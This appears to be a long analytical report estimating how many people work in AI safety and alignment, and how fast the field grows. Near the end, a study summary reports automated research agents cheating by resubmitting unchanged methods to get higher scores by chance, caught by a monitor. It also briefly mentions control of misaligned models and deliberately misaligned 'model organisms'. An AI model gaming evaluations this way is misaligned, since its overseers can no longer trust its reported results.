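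They found 9,634 authors whose papers contained safety terms but no ethics terms. That is 16 times McAleese's 2025 total, but only 1,233 of these authors (13%) had published two or more papers in about six years. Many of the rest could be students who contributed to one project, or specialists in another subject who helped with an experiment.

The figure of 1,233 is also an imprecise count of committed safety researchers. An author with ten safety papers and one that also mentions fairness goes into a "mixed" group, so people who publish a lot are more likely to be placed there. The mixed group has 2,328 authors with at least two papers. Some work mainly on safety and others mainly on ethics, but the totals do not show how many of each there are.

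The definition of safety is a bigger problem. *Whose Safety?*, the study that found 1,282 safety papers in 2025, also compared its classification with Roytburg and Miller's. Roytburg and Miller had labelled 1,882 papers that appeared in both collections as safety, but only 27% of these met the study's narrower definition, which covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems. Another 31% dealt with the reliability of narrower systems, and 32% were general machine learning papers, some of which used safety vocabulary in a different sense.

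If the authors with two or more papers divided the same way as the papers, about 340 of the 1,233 safety-only authors would meet the narrower definition. Adding the mixed group would raise the number to about 970. McAleese's 604 FTEs fall within that range, but this is weak support for his count, because authors may not divide as papers do and someone can write two papers in six years as a side interest.

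The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research on new technologies. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 academic articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO used a machine-learning model to find articles on anything commonly linked to safety or security, and warns that the model sometimes includes irrelevant ones.

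*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is much narrower, covering generative AI research at leading companies and universities. It divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with three authors from a university and one from a company counts mostly towards the university. By this count, the universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and the companies produced 255. The universities' larger share fits the complaint that lists of safety organisations miss many academics.

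| Study | Period | Safety publications | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Researching Alignment Research* | up to 2022 | 707 papers and 2,138 forum posts | arXiv and the Alignment Forum |
| ETO | 2018 to 2023 | about 45,000 | English-language academic articles |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020 to 2025 | 2,874, excluding those that also used ethics terms | twelve conferences |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | January 2020 to March 2025 | 693, with shared credit | leading companies and universities |
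| *Whose Safety?* | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | ten conferences |

Roytburg and Miller's total is similar to that of *Whose Safety?* partly by coincidence. Roytburg and Miller used a wider definition, but they did not have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Well over half of the papers in *Whose Safety?* date from 2025.

### From papers to full-time researchers

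Converting a number of papers into FTEs requires an estimate of how much labour an average paper takes. The 1,282 safety papers of 2025 would represent about 640 FTEs if each took six person-months, and about 2,560 if each took two person-years. None of these studies measured the labour per paper. It also varies by type of research, yet a theoretical paper by one author and a large experiment by twenty people each count as one paper.

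*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that nearly all of the long-run growth in computer science papers is explained by an increase in active authors, and that output per author rose only modestly between 2022 and 2025. If safety research follows the same pattern, the eightfold rise in safety papers between 2023 and 2025 came mostly from more people writing them. These people may not be new to AI research, and they may not work on safety full time.

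Paper counts are least informative about companies. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, ranks the German engineering firm Robert Bosch eighth among companies, with 93 articles. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, but Anthropic has the second-largest technical entry on McAleese's 2025 list. Some of the difference comes from ETO's broad definition, which can include work on the safety of industrial systems. But companies also publish research on their own websites or keep it private, and someone who spends a year testing an unreleased model may never appear as an author.

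## How the total changes with the definition of alignment work

Recent estimates of how many people work on alignment, or on AI risk more broadly, range from a handful of research groups to a few thousand people. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about which jobs count, and part of it comes from organisations and academics missing from some estimates.

### A few thousand people

80,000 Hours gives the highest current figure, estimating in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Besides AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, those risks include small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to bioweapons, war between great powers, and the treatment of AI systems whose welfare might matter. The total would presumably include someone who studies how a dictator could use AI.

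A companion article, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, repeats the figure but adds that not all of these people focus on AI that seeks power for its own ends, the risk closest to alignment. Even for that risk, 80,000 Hours considers a broad range of work helpful, including technical work such as interpretability, capability tests and information security, and policy work such as liability law, whistleblower protection and treaties. A few thousand is therefore at best an upper limit for alignment alone.

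80,000 Hours doesn't break down the figure. It starts from McAleese's 2025 count of 1,100 technical and non-technical people, and suggests that this may be too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. That description isn't quite right, since McAleese also listed Google DeepMind and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, though he did miss many academics.

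Getting from 1,100 to even 2,000 takes another 900 people. Adding the organisations McAleese probably missed to his technical list would supply about 140 to 320 of them. The remaining 600 to 750 would have to be academics, staff at companies and governments, or people working on the wider set of risks. There may well be that many, but the estimate rests on judgement.

To show how neglected the field is, 80,000 Hours compares its figure of a few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The two employee totals include all staff, so they compare poorly with a count of people who focus on a particular problem. A footnote in the companion article offers a better comparison, with the over 1,000 scientists the Nature Conservancy says it employs. If so, the charity's scientists outnumber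 the total staff on McAleese's technical list.

### Almost nobody

In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, a short LessWrong post, argued that almost nobody works on alignment. They counted only people trying to make sure that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is aligned with human values or follows human instructions. Nguyen and Barnett knew of roughly these:

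- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a research bet by its founder, Paul Christiano
- probably Sequent, a group whose launch had been announced the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind, namely its work on agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act) and some of its work on debate
- scattered people at universities or working independently, some of them around Berkeley

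A final entry consisted of two question marks. They gave no headcount.

Nguyen and Barnett classed much of the remaining safety work as indirect, including capability testing, risk assessment, policy, demonstrations, and "control", which means stopping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. They were less sure about research into how misalignment arises, which should perhaps count in part, and about training current models to behave well, which might also help with superintelligent ones. They added that many people align current models hoping that those models will help align their successors.

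They took no position on whether the field had its priorities wrong, and said that neither of them worked on alignment either.

Nguyen and Barnett originally titled their post "PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment". They later called that title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to say that almost nobody is "directly working on superintelligent alignment". They explained that they had written the post very quickly, after one of them talked to someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community did this work. They accepted that much of the community's other work, and perhaps all of it, ultimately aims at aligned superintelligence, but they still claimed that little work is unarguably direct. On that reading, their list is a minimum, because it leaves out every case that a reasonable person could dispute.

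Several commenters named groups that had been left out even though they met the narrow standard, including CORAL, Softmax and AE Studio. Another asked about MIRI and quoted its own Rob Bensinger as saying that it still has a very small alignment research team. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) might also qualify. Its founders want to design systems with safety guarantees that hold for superintelligence, which they distinguish from evaluation, interpretability and the training of existing models. Even with all of these groups added, the total would probably still be small.

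*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar argument. It estimated that there were 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people making AI more capable, and argued that barely any of the 300 were tackling the core difficulties. But its criterion was different, and it criticized many alignment researchers for doing theory with little connection to real models. Much of the work on Nguyen and Barnett's list is theoretical, so some of the few people they counted might not have met the earlier post's criterion.

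### The case for counting work on current models

The most detailed reply almost certainly came from Christiano, since a later commenter on *PSA* credits him with the objection. He guessed that a few hundred people do what he would call direct alignment work, which is far from "almost nobody". He had in mind research on supervising AI as it becomes more capable, on how training carries over to new situations (for example, whether a model trained to be honest on easy questions stays honest on hard ones), on interpretability, and on probing models for bad behaviour.

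Christiano agreed that far more effort goes into incremental improvements than into methods meant to work at any level of capability. One reason is that many researchers now hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and deal with later problems as they come. He thought that even someone who expects these researchers' methods to fail eventually would be stretching the definition to say they don't work on alignment.

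He was more willing to separate research that detects or studies misalignment from research that makes AI systems more aligned. Still, he thought it would be counterintuitive to tell people doing the first kind that they weren't working on alignment. If someone asked him for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign to study the problem.

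His estimate isn't based on a list, so it is no more reliable than the other guesses. His view on the definition carries more weight, because his own project is first on Nguyen and Barnett's list. He considers ARC's work some of the most promising in the field and thinks others undervalue foundational research, but he also thinks it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work doesn't help.

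Another commenter asked why ARC's theorists should count when ordinary interpretability researchers do not, and described ARC's research as an ambitious and speculative kind of interpretability. The commenter also argued that people who make released models more honest, shape a model's character or study how its training generalises are learning how to supervise AI at scale, although they don't publish the lessons. Any contact with current frontier models seemed to the commenter to disqualify a person from being counted.

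A third commenter found a similar problem with the Google DeepMind entry, which involved debate. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge an answer that the human doesn't fully understand. The commenter said that debate clearly won't work at every level of capability and only produces a reward for training, which isn't enough to guarantee an aligned system. If debate counts as alignment work, much of the work on current models should count too.

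These two objections are good, but they show only that Nguyen and Barnett applied their rule unevenly. Removing debate or adding the more ambitious interpretability projects would make the list more consistent.

One commenter who broadly agreed with the post suggested a middle category, "meta-alignment", for research that should help somebody solve alignment but doesn't include a plan for solving it. The commenter placed DeepMind's interpretability team in this category, along with much of the work at Anthropic and at two smaller groups, Redwood Research and Truthful AI. The commenter thought the field had quietly shifted from alignment to meta-alignment, perhaps partly because researchers study what is easiest to study.

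### Whether today's methods will carry over

The clearest defence of the narrow definition came from a commenter who was only partly persuaded by it. The commenter argued that aligning a superintelligent system may be so different from aligning a current one that success now is little evidence of success later. They also argued that people trying to fix current models will drift towards methods that work only because the model is weak, since those are the easiest to find. It would then make sense to reserve the word "alignment" for the harder problem. The commenter added that people inside AI companies probably know relevant things that outsiders don't, but also have incentives that could bias them.

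Training on human ratings is an example of a method that could depend on the model being weak. It works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, but 80,000 Hours warns that it might stop working once models are too advanced for humans to evaluate their outputs directly.

Nguyen and Barnett's wording also doesn't specify whether the methods must work for AI of any capability or only for the earliest superintelligent systems, a distinction one commenter drew. The second goal may be much easier, and it could be sufficient if those systems have enough time to work out how to align their successors.

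Commenters also disagreed about whether trial and error can solve the problem. One pointed out that Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and that steam engines came about 100 years before thermodynamics. Another replied that mistakes were acceptable then, and that an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed only five people, but that people might not get a second attempt with an uncontrolled superintelligence.

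According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, the forum user evhub considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

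Others are more confident. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough.

The narrow definition is a poor basis for a headcount because it excludes people based on a disputed forecast about whether their methods will work. A cancer researcher who tests a drug that later fails is still a cancer researcher. The narrow definition is more useful to someone who expects current methods to fail and wants to know how many people are working on an alternative.

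Formal definitions of alignment don't resolve the dispute either. 80,000 Hours collects six and says it largely avoids the word because people disagree so much about its use. Under Christiano's 2018 definition, an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, so training a current model to be honest clearly qualifies as alignment work. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 definition of full alignment requires that flawed objectives never cause unintended behaviour, whatever physically possible input the system receives. Someone could improve current models for years without getting close to that standard.

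### Five jobs under each definition

The five people in this example all work full time. A theorist looks for an alignment method that would work at any level of capability. An interpretability researcher works out what one part of a current model computes. A capability tester checks whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack. An engineer trains a company's production model to be honest, and a policy analyst drafts rules for reporting AI accidents.

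| Job | Nguyen and Barnett, 2026: a few groups | Christiano, 2026: a few hundred | McAleese's technical list, 2025: about 600 | Hilton, 2022: about 400 | 80,000 Hours: a few thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Interpretability researcher | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Capability tester | no | probably not | yes | yes | yes |
| Honesty engineer | probably not | yes | only on a full-time safety team | only if the work directly targets existential risk | probably |
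| Policy analyst | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Some of these answers are inferences. Christiano, for example, did not mention capability tests. These tests don't fit his description of direct alignment work well, because they measure what a model can do, and a perfectly aligned model could still be capable of a cyberattack.

Leaving out the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and the AI security entries would lower McAleese's total from 600 to about 500, which is consistent with Christiano's estimate of a few hundred. This adjustment is rough, because the Institute also does other kinds of safety research and many testers work elsewhere.

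Hilton's 400 and McAleese's 600 are not directly comparable, because only Hilton's figure includes people like the policy analyst.

The engineer is the hardest of the five to classify, because whether they count can depend on which team they are on. If the engineer moved from a full-time safety team to a general training team and kept doing the same work, McAleese's total would fall by one and Christiano's would stay the same.

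## How fast the field has grown

Technical AI safety has probably grown by 20 to 30% a year since 2022, enough to double roughly every three years. Nobody kept yearly records of its size, so every growth rate depends on a guess about the past or on a comparison between two counts that cover different organisations.

### Estimating past staff numbers

Most of the published growth rates come from McAleese. He used each listed organisation's founding year and estimated current staff to estimate its staff in earlier years (back-casting), then added up the organisations and fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals. His 2022 estimate was growth of 28% a year since 2000, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives 21% a year since 2010.

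The lower figure doesn't show that growth slowed, because McAleese assumed steady growth from almost nothing for the earlier figure and constant size for the later one.

If an organisation opened in 2015 and has 10 staff in 2025, assuming steady growth means it had about one person in 2015 and has grown by an average of 26% a year. Assuming constant size means it had 10 people in 2015 and hasn't grown. The constant-size assumption makes the field look bigger in the past and its growth look slower, since under that assumption the field grows only when somebody starts a new organisation.

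Applying both assumptions to the 2025 list shows how much depends on the choice:

| Year | FTEs, constant size | FTEs, steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2020 | 154 | 79 |
| 2022 | 386 | 157 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Average growth, 2010 to 2025 | 18% a year | 33% a year |

The 18% compares only the first and last years, which is why it differs a little from McAleese's 21%.

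A commenter named Daniel objected that the 2015 figure of 56 FTEs was too high. Daniel remembered the field at that time and would have guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed. Google DeepMind accounts for 30 of the 56 FTEs. Assuming steady growth gives an estimate of 25 for 2015, which fits Daniel's memory much better.

But assuming steady growth gives inaccurate estimates for recent years. It gives 157 FTEs for 2022, whereas McAleese's own count was 277, including 197 at named organisations. He pointed out that the assumption fails for organisations that hire quickly and then level off. The true figures for most years probably lie between the two columns.

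Both columns show growth speeding up around 2020. Under constant size, it rises from 12% a year in the 2010s to 31% a year between 2020 and 2025, and under steady growth, from 24% to 50%. McAleese's 21% understates the recent pace because it averages a slower decade with five much faster years.

### Growth between the 2022 and 2025 counts

Comparing the two counts avoids back-casting altogether. McAleese's rounded totals went from 300 to 600 in three years, so the annual growth rate is

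(600 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The unrounded totals, 277 and 604, give an annual growth rate of 30%. A field growing at an annual rate of r doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r) years, which is 3.6 years at 21%, 3 years at 26% and 2.8 years at 28%.

Some of this growth appears only because McAleese's second search was more thorough. Adding the 143 FTEs at organisations he had missed to the 2022 total, and removing the 80 people in its "Other" row, gives 340. Growth from 340 to 604 is 21% a year. This is probably too low, since many of the missing organisations had fewer staff in 2022 than in 2025. A range of 21 to 30% a year seems fair.

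Ryan Kidd of MATS gives a similar figure in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), where he estimates that "deployed research talent" is growing 25% a year. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, and it may not be independent of McAleese's estimate, because he shared data with McAleese. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 25% a year, it would become only about six times larger. Reaching 10 times would require growth of 33% a year, and reaching 100 times would require 78%.

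McAleese also compared his 2022 forecast of 484 FTEs in 2025 with his new count of 604, and found the forecast was about 20% too low. Without the 143 FTEs at organisations he had missed in 2022, the new count would be 461, slightly below the forecast. The forecast was therefore too low mainly because the 2022 list was incomplete, and its growth rate of 28% a year was a reasonable guess.

His forecast for organisations was much less accurate. In 2022 he estimated that their number was growing by 14% a year and would double from 20 to 40 by 2029. The 2025 list already has 66 active organisations, and his newer estimate of their growth is 24% a year.

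Combining figures from different sources can give a much higher but unreliable growth rate. Growth from 50 people in 2020 to 620 in 2025 would be 65% a year, but the 50 comes from Piper's 2018 article, and correcting the date lowers the rate to 43%. Piper was also repeating somebody's guess about a small community, whereas McAleese reached 620 by searching for organisations and included security and capability testing. His 2025 list implies that 79 to 154 people were already doing this wider range of work in 2020.

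For non-technical work, McAleese reports growth of about 30% a year from a straight-line model. But a straight line has no single percentage growth rate, because adding 50 people a year is 50% growth for a field of 100 and 10% for a field of 500. He also found that the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, or at least 88% a year. However, researchers choose their own tags, and some may have added a fashionable one without changing their work.

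### The apparent slowdown in 2025

One reader noticed that McAleese's curves flatten in 2025 and asked whether growth was levelling off. In the corrected table, organisations that opened in 2025 add only 24 FTEs, and the three that closed in 2024 remove 25.

McAleese replied that he had made the count in September, before the rest of that year's new organisations had opened. This explains only part of the drop. The table lists five organisations that opened in the first nine months or so of 2025, a rate of roughly seven a year, compared with 15 in 2024.

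New organisations are also hard to find. In September 2022, McAleese knew of six technical organisations that had opened that year, but his 2025 table lists 14 founded in 2022. If he has missed new organisations at a similar rate this time, a later edition will list many more founded in 2025.

The constant-size assumption also makes the final year look flat whenever most hiring happens at existing organisations. If Anthropic hired 10 safety researchers in 2025, McAleese's method would count them in every year since 2021, so they would add nothing to growth in 2025.

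No newer reliable count seems to exist. An April 2026 review of hiring in AI safety found no workforce estimate from after 2023 that its author considered high quality. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gave a rough estimate in March 2026, but only for the AI companies. Extending McAleese's count, growing at 21 to 30% a year, gives about 770 to 840 FTEs by December 2026, on his definition of the field.

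At those rates, technical AI safety would reach 3,000 people between 2031 and 2034. About that many researchers worked on the Human Genome Project, according to McAleese, who got his historical figures from ChatGPT. He thinks the project shows that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, and that the field could be using its existing resources much faster.

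### Comparison with capabilities research

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner puts the number of alignment researchers at 300 and the number of people doing capabilities research at perhaps 100,000, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. The two figures use different standards.

The 300 came from McAleese's count of people who work full time on reducing existential risk. Aschenbrenner based the 100,000 on attendance at ICML, a machine-learning conference that drew 30,000 people in 2021. The 100,000 could easily include a PhD student who uses machine learning to identify crop diseases, even though that work does nothing to bring more powerful AI closer. McAleese said his own figure for capabilities researchers would be far lower, because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward.

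Defining both safety research and AI research broadly gives a less extreme ratio. ETO's wide definition of safety covers about 2% of AI research articles, or roughly one safety article for every 50 others. Defining both narrowly would mean comparing McAleese's list with the researchers who improve the most capable models, but nobody has counted those researchers.

The number of people working on capabilities also depends heavily on the definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. It trained a classifier to recognise job adverts for people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI, then used employee profiles to estimate how many people hold such jobs. CSET's estimate is well below earlier ones because it leaves out workers who only use AI tools, but it is still about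 860 times McAleese's worldwide total for technical safety. Most of the change from Aschenbrenner's 2023 ratio comes from the new definition, so comparing the two ratios doesn't show that safety has fallen far behind.

Growth rates are easier to compare, because they depend more on a consistent definition than a perfect one. A commenter on McAleese's 2025 analysis argued that capabilities research is growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than his 21% figure for safety. If capabilities staff grew by 35% a year and safety staff by 26%, the ratio of capabilities to safety staff would double in about ten years.

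The commenter relied on figures that also appear in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*:

- OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, or nearly 80% a year.
- Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period, which is at least 32% a year.
- The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, which is 41% a year.

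None of these figures covers only people who make AI more capable. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to separate those people from staff who sell the product or do other machine-learning research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during this period, so it presumably hired many people for sales and customer support.

The comparison also mixes periods and measures. McAleese's 21% is an average since 2010, while the company figures start in 2021. His two counts give growth of 26 to 30% a year from 2022 to 2025, close to the bottom of the commenter's range. If capabilities growth is measured in papers, safety growth should be too. Safety papers at the conferences covered by *Whose Safety?* increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025, far faster than machine-learning papers in general. It is therefore unclear whether the capabilities workforce, though certainly much larger, is growing faster than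 the safety workforce.

### How many people are entering the field

Many junior researchers now enter AI safety through fellowships, which pay them to do supervised research for a few months. The April 2026 review forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year. That is more than three times the number of FTEs on McAleese's technical list.

At 26% growth, a field of 604 people adds about 160 a year. If that is right, fewer than one in ten fellowship graduates can be moving into a new full-time technical job. Some will have done more than one fellowship, some will already have worked in the field, and others will go into policy or return to a degree. Or McAleese's list may omit many of the places where graduates end up.

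Little is known about how many programme graduates stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. A compilation of data from several programmes also gave a figure of about 80%, but its compiler listed several reasons to distrust it. MATS is unusually prestigious, so the share is probably lower for shorter or remote programmes. If 80% of the 2026 graduates did stay, they would add at least 1,600 people in one year, which is hard to reconcile with any estimate of recent growth.

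MATS is expanding quickly. It has trained more than 527 researchers since 2021, according to its August 2026 job advert *Recruiting Lead*. Another advert, *Program Talent Manager*, describes plans for at least three cohorts a year, each with 100 or more fellows. At that rate, MATS would train more fellows in two years than it did in its first five years.

Fellows also do research during their training. Anthropic's fellows, for example, studied how a model can pass on a preference for owls through training data made up only of numbers. The autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS lasts ten weeks. If 300 fellows a year each worked full time for that long, they would supply about 58 FTEs, nearly three times the 20 that McAleese lists for MATS.

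Competition for places at MATS has increased sharply. Kidd says the program accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Its acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% in winter 2026.

In the comments on Kidd's post, one reader argued that the typical fellow had nonetheless become worse. They claimed that by the end of the programme half the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk, and suspected that many were attracted by well-paid machine-learning jobs. Kidd disagreed and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. He thought the reader was noticing a move from theoretical to experimental research. Better coding scores can't resolve the disagreement, because it is partly about what a safety researcher needs to know.

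### Why more applicants don't mean more researchers

Organisations have trouble absorbing the new people because they have too few senior researchers to supervise them. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost independently, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

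Money alone won't remove this limit quickly, because it takes years to become a senior researcher. Teichman found a different obstacle at some larger organisations, which had room for more people but couldn't get approval to hire them.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) describes what it is like to apply for jobs in the field, based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter it and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, and a hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to advance. Yet some jobs stayed open for months. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team.

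Several interviewees thought that organisations were too afraid of hiring the wrong person and paid too little attention to what they lost by leaving a post empty. The sample is small and consists mostly of people still trying to enter the field, so it may exaggerate the problem. Some applications were also misleading. One recruiter met candidates who could not discuss the experience on their CVs, and another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

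Applications to a programme can double in a year when the number of jobs has barely changed, so the number of applicants is a poor measure of how fast the field is growing.

### Does headcount measure research capacity?

Even an accurate headcount says little about how much research gets done. McAleese looked at this in 2022 using Lotka's law, a rule about how unevenly researchers publish:

Y = C ÷ Xⁿ,

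where Y is the number of authors who have published X items, C is the number who have published exactly one, and n is usually about 2.

McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted six months of posts on the Alignment Forum. With 80 authors who posted once, and a maximum of six posts per author, the formula gives roughly 109 authors and 163 posts. The 29 or so authors who posted more than once wrote about half of the posts.

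He then doubled C, found that the number of posts doubled too, and concluded that a field's output grows in proportion to its size. But the formula guarantees this result, because C multiplies every term and doubling it must double the total as long as n stays the same. His conclusion depends on whether newcomers will be as productive as the people already there, which Lotka's law doesn't predict. If newcomers are less experienced and have to share the same few mentors, output will grow more slowly than headcount.

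McAleese adopted Lotka's law after a reader told him it was more accurate than Price's law, under which the square root of the number of contributors produces half the work. In a field of 400, that would be 20 people, and doubling the field to 800 would raise the number to only 28. McAleese cautioned that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress, since extra researchers help most when a large problem can be split into parts.

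AI agents could weaken the link between headcount and output much further. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could do one kind of alignment research without human guidance. The agents' task was to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks.

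Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up and spend about 30 minutes training the model on one GPU. A separate program then tested the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the scores to choose its next idea. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

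(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

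Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the agents could learn from each attempt while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' best result was also picked from about 150 scored methods, so luck probably helped. The experiment does show that agents can try far more ideas than people can. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding GPUs, which would pay a researcher for about six and a half hours.

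A second experiment more closely resembled the work of a frontier company. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

This labour does not fit naturally into an FTE count. Five agents running for 48 hours work a total of 240 hours, equal to six working weeks for one person, but they spend much of that time on attempts that a good researcher might skip. People also still have to choose what to measure and check the agents for cheating. A monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

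So far, the evidence covers only problems that a benchmark or automated audit can measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research, where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. Agents like these could greatly increase the output of an engineer who trains models to be honest, but they might not help a theorist much in looking for a method that would work on superintelligent AI.

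The organisations Teichman interviewed already expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose research directions and judge what AI systems produce. If the organisations are right, the field's output could keep rising after its headcount levels off.

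## Alignment staff inside the frontier AI companies

Two people have counted the safety staff at the frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models, and their totals differ by a factor of more than four. In September 2025, McAleese counted 85 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reportedly counted about 373 people at those three companies and xAI. On McAleese's figures, the companies employ about one in seven of the people in technical AI safety. Replacing his figures for the companies with Olson's total raises that share to about two in five.

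### Two counts of the same companies

Olson counted people in "safety-oriented roles" and wrote that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The numbers come secondhand from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column. The summary puts the four companies' combined workforce at more than 11,000, which makes the safety staff about 3.4% of the total.

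Mentat also repeats reports that OpenAI has roughly 200 safety staff and xAI has two or three. If Olson's total includes those staff, that leaves about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Olson, March 2026, according to Mentat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | about 170 with Google DeepMind (by subtraction) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | see Anthropic |
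| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| xAI | not listed | two or three |
| Total | 85 | about 373 |

Neither count covers Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. McAleese has a separate row for Meta, with five FTEs.

### Why the totals are so far apart

The totals differ by 288 people, about 185 of them at OpenAI. The reported OpenAI figure is 13 times McAleese's, but the figure for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is about 2.4 times his. A wider definition of safety would normally raise every company's count by a similar multiple. Either OpenAI has unusually many safety staff outside its research teams, or McAleese's count of 15 for OpenAI is much too low.

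Both may be true. McAleese based his company rows on research agendas and publications, so he could easily have missed staff who publish little, such as those who test unreleased models or stop customers from misusing released ones.

Mentat points out that Olson's column does not define "safety", and that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and trust-and-safety staff enforce the rules on what customers may do with it. Someone who reviews accounts suspected of running scams works in safety in the ordinary sense but does no research on what AI systems are trying to do.

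Policy staff explain little of the gap. McAleese's non-technical list has 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and omits Anthropic. Counting these 20 FTEs raises his company total from 85 to 105.

The six months between the counts explain more of the difference, but not all of it. If safety staff at the companies grew at 26% a year, like the field as a whole, 85 people would have become about 95 by March 2026. Anthropic's whole workforce has grown far faster, at about 170% a year since the end of 2024. At that rate, 85 would have become about 140.

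The later date, the policy staff and xAI together account for fewer than 80 of the 288 people, even assuming the fastest growth. The other 200 or more must be staff in jobs that McAleese didn't mean to count, or researchers he missed.

Both counts are meant to cover only people who work on safety full time, so part-time work doesn't help to explain the gap, but both counts understate the labour involved. If 500 engineers at a company each spent a tenth of their time making its models more honest, their work would add up to 50 FTEs, and neither count would include it.

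The number of alignment and interpretability researchers at these companies is therefore probably between 85 and 373. Olson's total almost certainly includes people who do other kinds of work, but neither count shows where in that range the true number falls.

### The companies' share over time

McAleese's figures suggest that the three companies' share of the field fell from 20% in 2022 to 14% in 2025, although their combined headcount rose from 55 to 85. Anthropic's headcount rose from 15 to 40, while OpenAI's fell from 20 to 15.

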